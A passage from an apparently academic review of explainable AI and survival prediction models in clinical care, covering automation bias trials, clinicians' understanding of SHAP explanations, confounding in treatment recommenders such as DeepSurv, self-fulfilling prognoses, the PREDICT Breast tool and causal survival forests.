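In the trial, clinicians diagnosed about 73 per cent of cases correctly without AI. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heatmaps, the loss was still 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). The heatmaps therefore prevented little of the loss, even though they exposed the model's bias. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, said the difficulty was that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. This raises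 doubts about the FDA's Criterion 4, which relies on doctors being able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves.

Several of the same researchers have since tried hiding doubtful predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for the same condition. On the questions that the model got wrong, clinicians treated 62 per cent correctly without AI and 50 per cent after seeing the wrong prediction. Another group instead saw a message that the model was deferring to them. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians more often withheld a treatment that the patient needed, as if they took the message to mean that nothing was wrong, although all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide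 which predictions to hide. A hospital would have to estimate which predictions were wrong, so it might see a smaller benefit.

Explanations fail to expose errors perhaps partly because doctors do not turn to them when something looks wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked during simulated cases. The physicians looked more at unsafe suggestions than at safe ones, but when a suggestion was unsafe they did not look noticeably more at any of the four types of explanation.

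A persuasive reason can also make an error harder to reject. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with the help of a language model. When the physician was initially wrong and the model right, the share who switched to the model's answer was 34 per cent without a supporting citation and 77 per cent with one. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the share who kept their answer was 92 per cent without a citation and 35 per cent with one. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. A SHAP chart also offers a different kind of support, since it describes the model's calculation rather than citing outside evidence.

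Experience usually gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice, contrary to the I3LUNG result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. Experience may help more in reading mammograms than in predicting survival, because a radiologist can check a suggestion against the image, whereas an oncologist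 cannot see in a patient's record how long that patient will live.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Asking clinicians what they think of explanations is easier than testing their decisions, but even this is rare. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which only 11 per cent relied on feedback from health professionals. They interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. The interviewees saw one patient's prediction explained by a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and an "anchor" (a rule listing conditions that are enough to produce the prediction).

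Most interviewees preferred SHAP because the chart was easy to understand. They found anchors too superficial. They liked counterfactuals because these suggested possible actions, despite the risk of reading them as causal. Haas and colleagues suggest a quick overview with more detail available on request.

People can prefer a chart without understanding it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested how well people understood explanations of QCancer, a regression tool that British GPs can use to estimate the risk that a patient has cancer. Most of the participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, could identify the most important feature in a SHAP chart. But when asked to choose the correct description of a feature's percentage from four options, only an estimated 32 per cent of the public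 and 24 per cent of the students did so, when guessing would give 25 per cent. The students still rated their understanding of these charts at 6.2 out of 10. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have been too hard.

A simpler method did not clearly solve the problem. It reports how much the predicted risk would fall if one feature returned to a healthy baseline while the rest stayed the same. For an invented 65-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 31.9 per cent, the fall was 30.8 points for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for age, 22.1 for indigestion, 17.7 for heavy smoking and 11.3 for loss of appetite. Each figure is correct, but they add up to about 111 points, more than three times her total risk, so a patient who took them for shares of that risk would be badly misled. Participants said they understood this method better than SHAP, especially as text, but they were not significantly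 better at recognising what its figures meant.

Clinicians may prefer an explanation that has little to do with the model. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, about a network that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. This task is closer to survival prediction than those in the other surveys, though the network predicts a yes-or-no outcome rather than a survival curve. Fifteen participants preferred written reasons, 12 preferred LIME, and none preferred highlights based on the network's internal weights, partly because these picked out words such as "of" and "with". A separate language model, GPT-4, wrote the reasons from the patient's notes and the predicted outcome, without access to the network's calculations. The reasons may have been medically sensible, but clinicians could not use them to find faults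 in the network.

Explanation methods also disagree with each other, as the heart failure example in an earlier section showed. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. The interviewees saw alerts that a patient was about to deteriorate, each with two conflicting lists of the main factors. Most were not troubled by the conflict, provided that the alert was accurate. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would examine the patient anyway.

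This attitude makes sense for an alarm, which someone can check at the bedside within minutes, but it is poorly suited to a five-year survival prediction, which no examination can confirm. Every alert in the interviews was also correct, so the clinicians never had to decide whether conflicting explanations were a sign of a mistaken prediction. They expected to rely less on explanations as they gained experience of a tool's accuracy, and several thought junior staff needed explanations most.

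Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are also a poor measure of how much it influences them. In the sepsis experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained suggestions. In the eye-tracking study, such ratings did not match the time spent looking at the explanations. Reports that clinicians like a survival model's charts are therefore weak evidence that the charts would benefit patients.

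### A better prognosis without a different decision

The experiment closest to clinical use of survival models did not include explanations. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025), gave clinicians written cases and randomly varied whether and how they saw a predicted risk of death. The predictions made the clinicians' own prognoses more accurate, and showing the risk itself helped more than showing only how it compared with a reference. But the predictions did not change the clinicians' main decisions about whether to refer the patient to palliative care and whether to start planning for the end of life.

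The clinicians may have already considered these steps appropriate, or they may have needed more than a prognosis to change their minds. Parikh and colleagues propose adding explanations in future experiments, which would test whether a stated reason changes what clinicians do.

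## Does a predicted survival curve justify a treatment?

Clinicians can have good reason to leave a treatment plan unchanged after seeing a prognosis. A survival curve typically predicts how long a patient will live under usual care. To choose treatment A over treatment B, a team needs to know the treatment effect, which is how much longer the patient would live with A than with B. A patient with a 20 per cent chance of surviving five years may gain nothing from chemotherapy if the tumour resists it, while a patient with an 80 per cent chance may gain several percentage points.

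Deciding whether to treat a patient requires a prediction of survival with the treatment and another without it, and a model trained only on treated patients supplies only the first. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 58 prognostic studies of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 included only patients who had been on the machine, yet 11 were meant to help doctors decide whether to start it. Similarly, a prediction of how a lung cancer patient will fare on immunotherapy, such as I3LUNG's, has to be compared with a prediction of how the same patient would fare without it.

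### Subtracting two predictions

DeepSurv's treatment recommender runs the network with each treatment for the same patient and subtracts one risk score, g, from the other:

rec(x) = g(x, A) − g(x, B)

The baseline hazard cancels, so the result is the log hazard ratio between the treatments for this patient. If the scores are 0.4 with A and 1.1 with B, the difference is −0.7. The predicted hazard with A is exp(−0.7), or about 0.5, times the hazard with B, so the program recommends A. A plain Cox model would give every patient the same difference, and therefore the same recommendation.

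Katzman and colleagues state the assumption that all patients share a baseline hazard. The recommender also requires treated and untreated patients with the same recorded features to be comparable, so that any difference in their survival comes from the treatment. The oesophageal tool's treatment-specific curves depend on this too.

Katzman and colleagues first tested DeepSurv's treatment recommender on simulated patients with randomly assigned treatments. Patients who happened to receive the recommended treatment had a median survival of 4.1 months, compared with 2.8 for the others. But in the simulation, treatment could only raise the hazard, by up to ten times. The best advice was therefore to treat nobody, so the test could not show whether DeepSurv can identify patients who would benefit.

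To test DeepSurv on real data, Katzman and colleagues trained it on data from 1,546 women with breast cancer in Rotterdam and applied it to 686 women in a German randomised trial. Median survival was 40.1 months among women whose treatment matched the recommendation and 31.8 months among the rest. Testing on a trial is a strength, because doctors had not chosen the treatments. However, if hormone therapy helps most women, giving it to everyone would also produce a gap. The researchers did not test this, so the result does not show that personal recommendations are better than giving every woman the same treatment.

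### When treated patients were healthier to begin with

Outside trials, doctors often choose treatments for reasons that also affect survival. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion confounding by indication. In the invented example below, surgery has no effect on survival. Fit patients have a 70 per cent chance of surviving and frail patients 30 per cent, with or without surgery, but surgeons mostly operate on fit patients.

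| | Surgery | No surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Fit patients | 80 | 20 |
| Frail patients | 20 | 80 |
| Survivors among the fit | 56 | 14 |
| Survivors among the frail | 6 | 24 |
| Survivors per 100 patients | 62 | 38 |

If nobody recorded fitness, a model trained on these patients would predict 62 per cent survival with surgery and 38 per cent without. Surgery would appear to halve the hazard, and DeepSurv's recommender would choose it for everyone. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated, since 62 of every 100 surgical patients survive. More patients or a better network would only help estimate the same two figures more precisely. A frail patient who had the operation because of these predictions would still have a 30 per cent chance of survival.

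Recording fitness solves the problem only if the record is accurate. If staff classify one patient in five wrongly, the apparent benefit of surgery among patients recorded as fit falls only from 24 percentage points to 18. The widely differing performance scores in Southampton and Oxford may contain such errors.

Confounding can also make a useful treatment look harmful, as it did for chemotherapy in the SurvKAN formula. van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of cardiovascular risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, it predicts an 11 per cent risk over five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8 per cent. This is not a reason for her to stop taking her tablets, because the most likely explanation is that past high blood pressure led doctors to prescribe them and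 also raised the risk.

Adding features until a model predicts well does not guarantee a correct estimate of a treatment's effect. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that the features other than the treatment must account for confounding and must not be consequences of the treatment. A model of covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million UK adults estimated a lower hazard for current smokers than for non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so it probably attributed part of the harm from smoking to that disease. The result almost led France to leave smokers out of its shielding policy.

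These problems are common in cancer data. Kumar, Guss and colleagues tried to reproduce 141 randomised trials using records from the US National Cancer Database (*Evaluation of the Use of Cancer Registry Data for Comparative Effectiveness Research*, 2020). Depending on the analysis, 56 to 70 per cent of the hazard ratios for survival agreed with the trial's. No feature of a trial appeared to predict agreement, so a hospital could not easily tell in advance which comparisons to trust.

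### Explaining the treatment feature

A post-hoc explanation can make a confounded effect look like a real one. Chen (2026) developed a boosted tree model of disease-free survival after breast cancer surgery, using 1,231 patients from one institution. SHAP ranked endocrine therapy and chemotherapy among the main contributors to the predictions. Trials have shown that endocrine therapy works, but its contribution to a prediction does not measure the size of its benefit. Doctors prescribe it for tumours with hormone receptors, which tend to have a better outlook in the early years, so its contribution may partly reflect the type of tumour.

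The surgery example shows how a Shapley value carries over the error. With equal numbers of surgical and other patients as the reference group, average predicted survival is 50 per cent. The prediction for a surgical patient is 62 per cent, and the Shapley value attributes the whole difference of 12 percentage points to surgery. This correctly describes the model's prediction, even though the operation does not affect survival.

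Even if staff record fitness perfectly and the model learns that only fitness matters, surgery can still receive a share of the prediction, as retirement did in the earlier example. A fit surgical patient now has a predicted survival of 70 per cent, 20 points above average. If the program uses only combinations that occur in the data, surgery receives 6 of those points.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

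A prognosis can also change the outcomes later used to judge it. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients most likely to benefit.

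The table adds invented figures, with equal numbers of patients in the two groups.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Under the policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. Yet the model's AUC, which measures how well it separates survivors from non-survivors, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

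A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40 per cent survival for a group in which only 20 per cent now survive. But if the hospital then retrained the model on recent patients, the prediction would fall to 20 per cent and look accurate again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after it comes into use only if it leaves treatment unchanged or changes it only where treatment has no effect. Worse calibration can therefore be a sign of success, as when doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk and fewer of them die than the model predicted.

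The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, but the mechanism could also operate in more complex settings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a rule that denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10 per cent. If the rule excludes people who have had stem cell transplants, their survival may get worse, and nobody would notice if better equipment later made ECMO worthwhile for them.

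Sometimes the patient would have died even if doctors had not acted on the prediction. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* still counts these cases as self-fulfilling, because acting on the prediction changes how the patient dies, and doctors then cannot learn whether the prediction was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. A hospital could do this only if it recorded which decisions those were.

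The model in the radiotherapy example is readable, with a single feature that everyone understands, but that would not have prevented the harm because the hospital did not know what radiotherapy did for each group. Readability can help when a feature's effect looks odd. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death because such patients had often received intensive hospital care. A doctor who saw asthma listed as protective would have reason to object before sending those patients home.

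van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a randomised trial in which only some caregivers have access to the model. Such a trial could justify using it, but it would not supply a reason for treating a particular patient.

### Applying trial results to a prognosis

PREDICT Breast, an online tool for women who have had surgery for early breast cancer, combines a prognosis with treatment effects from randomised trials. Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah (2024), in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model*, fitted Cox models to records of 35,474 women from the east of England. They fixed the effects of treatment on the hazard of dying from breast cancer at values from meta-analyses of trials, rather than estimating them from these women, whose doctors had chosen their treatments. The hazard ratios were 0.68 for hormone therapy, 0.78 for chemotherapy and 0.84 for radiotherapy.

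A woman's predicted survival with chemotherapy is her survival without it raised to the power 0.78, the same rule as in the Cox example, and the benefit is the difference between the two. The table leaves out deaths from other causes. The last column applies the thresholds of the Cambridge Breast Unit, which usually advises against chemotherapy when the ten-year benefit is below 3 percentage points and in favour of it when the benefit is above 5.

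| Ten-year survival without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy | Benefit, points | Usual advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.1% | 2.1 | Against |
| 80% | 84.0% | 4.0 | Depends on her preferences and other factors |
| 70% | 75.7% | 5.7 | In favour |

A clinician could tell the woman in the middle row:

"Without chemotherapy, about 20 in 100 women like you would die of breast cancer within ten years. In trials, chemotherapy lowered the death rate from breast cancer by about a fifth, so with treatment about 16 would die of it."

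This gives her a reason for the treatment as well as a forecast, and she can weigh four fewer deaths in 100 against the side effects. The tool also accounts for harm from chemotherapy, which raises the hazard of dying from other causes by about 20 per cent.

The main assumption is that each treatment has the same relative effect on every woman. The trials support an average effect, but a particular woman's tumour may respond better or worse. Grootes and colleagues also had no details of the drugs used, so they assumed a standard chemotherapy regimen and five years of hormone therapy.

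The prognosis also has to assume no treatment. According to *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* (Wolbink, van Bodegom-Vos and colleagues, 2026), the baseline in version 3.0 reflected outcomes averaged across treated patients. This makes the predicted benefit too small. If 84 per cent of women survive after chemotherapy and the tool uses that figure as survival without chemotherapy, the predicted benefit is 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.0. Version 3.1 corrects the baseline for the treatment received.

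Wolbink and colleagues tested version 3.1 on 11,041 Dutch women aged 70 or over. It predicted that 60 per cent would be alive after ten years, but only 48 per cent were. The five-year error was 1 percentage point for women with no other illness and 34 points for those with five or more, because the tool has no input for other illnesses. A woman who dies of heart disease cannot benefit from avoiding a later death from breast cancer, so overestimating survival can lead to overtreatment. For example, if chemotherapy would raise a woman's ten-year breast cancer survival from 80 to 84 per cent, her overall survival would rise by 3 points if she had a 75 per cent chance of not dying of other causes, but by only 2 points if that chance were 50 per cent.

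Accurate prognosis therefore matters to the decision, though it cannot justify the treatment alone. A random survival forest could replace the Cox model in such a tool if it predicted survival without treatment. The clinician could still explain why chemotherapy should help, but not why the starting risk was 20 in 100. Explaining the benefit would meet much of the demand for a reason, and the team would mainly need evidence that the forest was well calibrated for women like this one.

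### Estimating a separate effect for each kind of patient

A causal survival forest estimates how the treatment effect varies between patients. Cui, Kosorok and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects with right-censored data via causal survival forests*, define the effect as the average difference in survival time between treating and not treating patients with given features, counted up to a maximum follow-up time. The method has four main steps:

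1. It estimates each patient's chance of receiving the treatment, e, and expected outcome, m, from the features.
2. It corrects for censoring, using estimates of who drops out and how long they would have lived.
3. It grows trees whose splits separate patients with different treatment effects, whereas an ordinary survival forest separates patients with different survival.
4. For a new patient, it weights past patients by shared leaves, as a conditional inference forest does, and estimates the effect from the weighted data.

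Without censoring or weights, the estimate in the last step is

effect = Σ (W − e)(Y − m) / Σ (W − e)²

where W is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, and Y is the outcome. In the surgery example, 80 per cent of fit patients have the operation and 70 per cent survive, so e = 0.8 and m = 0.7. Survival is 70 per cent with or without surgery, so the differences from m average zero in both groups and the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. If fitness is unrecorded, e and m are both 0.5. Survival is then 0.12 above m with surgery and 0.12 below it without, and the formula gives the same false benefit of 0.24 as before.

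The method therefore needs the same assumption as DeepSurv's recommender, that the recorded features include everything that affected both who received the treatment and how long they survived. Censoring must also be independent of survival time, given the features and the treatment. Patients of every kind must also have had some chance of receiving either option. If surgeons never operate on frail patients, the data cannot show how surgery would affect them.

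When these assumptions hold, estimating the treatment effect directly can help. In four simulations with 2,000 training patients, Cui and colleagues' causal forest got the direction of the effect wrong for 2 to 20 per cent of test patients, compared with 14 to 24 per cent for a random survival forest with treatment as a feature. The causal forest also provides confidence intervals, but its 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect 83 to 98 per cent of the time at the points tested.

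A later benchmark, *SurvHTE-Bench* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It compared 53 methods on 40 simulated datasets, some designed to break the assumptions. No method was best on every dataset. The method with the best average rank was closely related to DeepSurv's recommender. It trains one DeepSurv network with treatment as a feature and takes the difference between the predicted survival times with and without treatment. Causal survival forests were competitive overall but did much worse when some kinds of patient always or never received the treatment. In one scenario with more than 70 per cent censoring, nearly every method misestimated even the average effect.

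In *Causal Survival Forests with Negative Controls*, Gao, Hong and colleagues (2026) try to relax the assumption about unrecorded features by using proxies for the missing information. One proxy must reflect the hidden factor but not be affected by the treatment. For example, a walking test from the year before surgery might reflect fitness. Another must be related to the choice of treatment but not directly affect survival. Researchers cannot confirm from the data that a proxy meets these conditions.

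Gao and colleagues applied the method to 1,083 patients from an HIV trial to estimate the benefit over 1,000 days of adding a second drug. With the ordinary causal forest, the largest estimated gain was 14 days, at about age 47. With proxies, it was 6 days, at about age 62, and the estimates for the youngest patients were slightly negative. But one proxy was the CD4 immune cell count about 20 weeks into treatment. HIV drugs are meant to raise that count, so it probably broke the rule that treatment must not affect a proxy. Gao and colleagues call their choice of proxies exploratory.

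A causal survival forest gives a team a figure it needs, such as an extra four months of life with surgery for patients like this one. But it has 2,000 trees by default and uses further forests to estimate e, m and censoring, so it is at least as opaque as an ordinary survival forest. A clinician could not see why the estimate is four months for one patient and one month for another. Cui and colleagues partly address this with a short regression that summarises how the effect changes with a few chosen features. The regression might show that the benefit shrinks with age, but it describes a trend across patients and can miss what is unusual about one of them.

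The assumption most likely to fail is that the model's features include the things that decide who gets an operation. A surgeon can judge this from the list of features, which is easier than examining the trees. Data from a randomised trial would remove this worry, but few trials are large enough to show how the treatment's effect differs from patient to patient. In the HIV data, the intervals around the effect at each age were wide with both methods.
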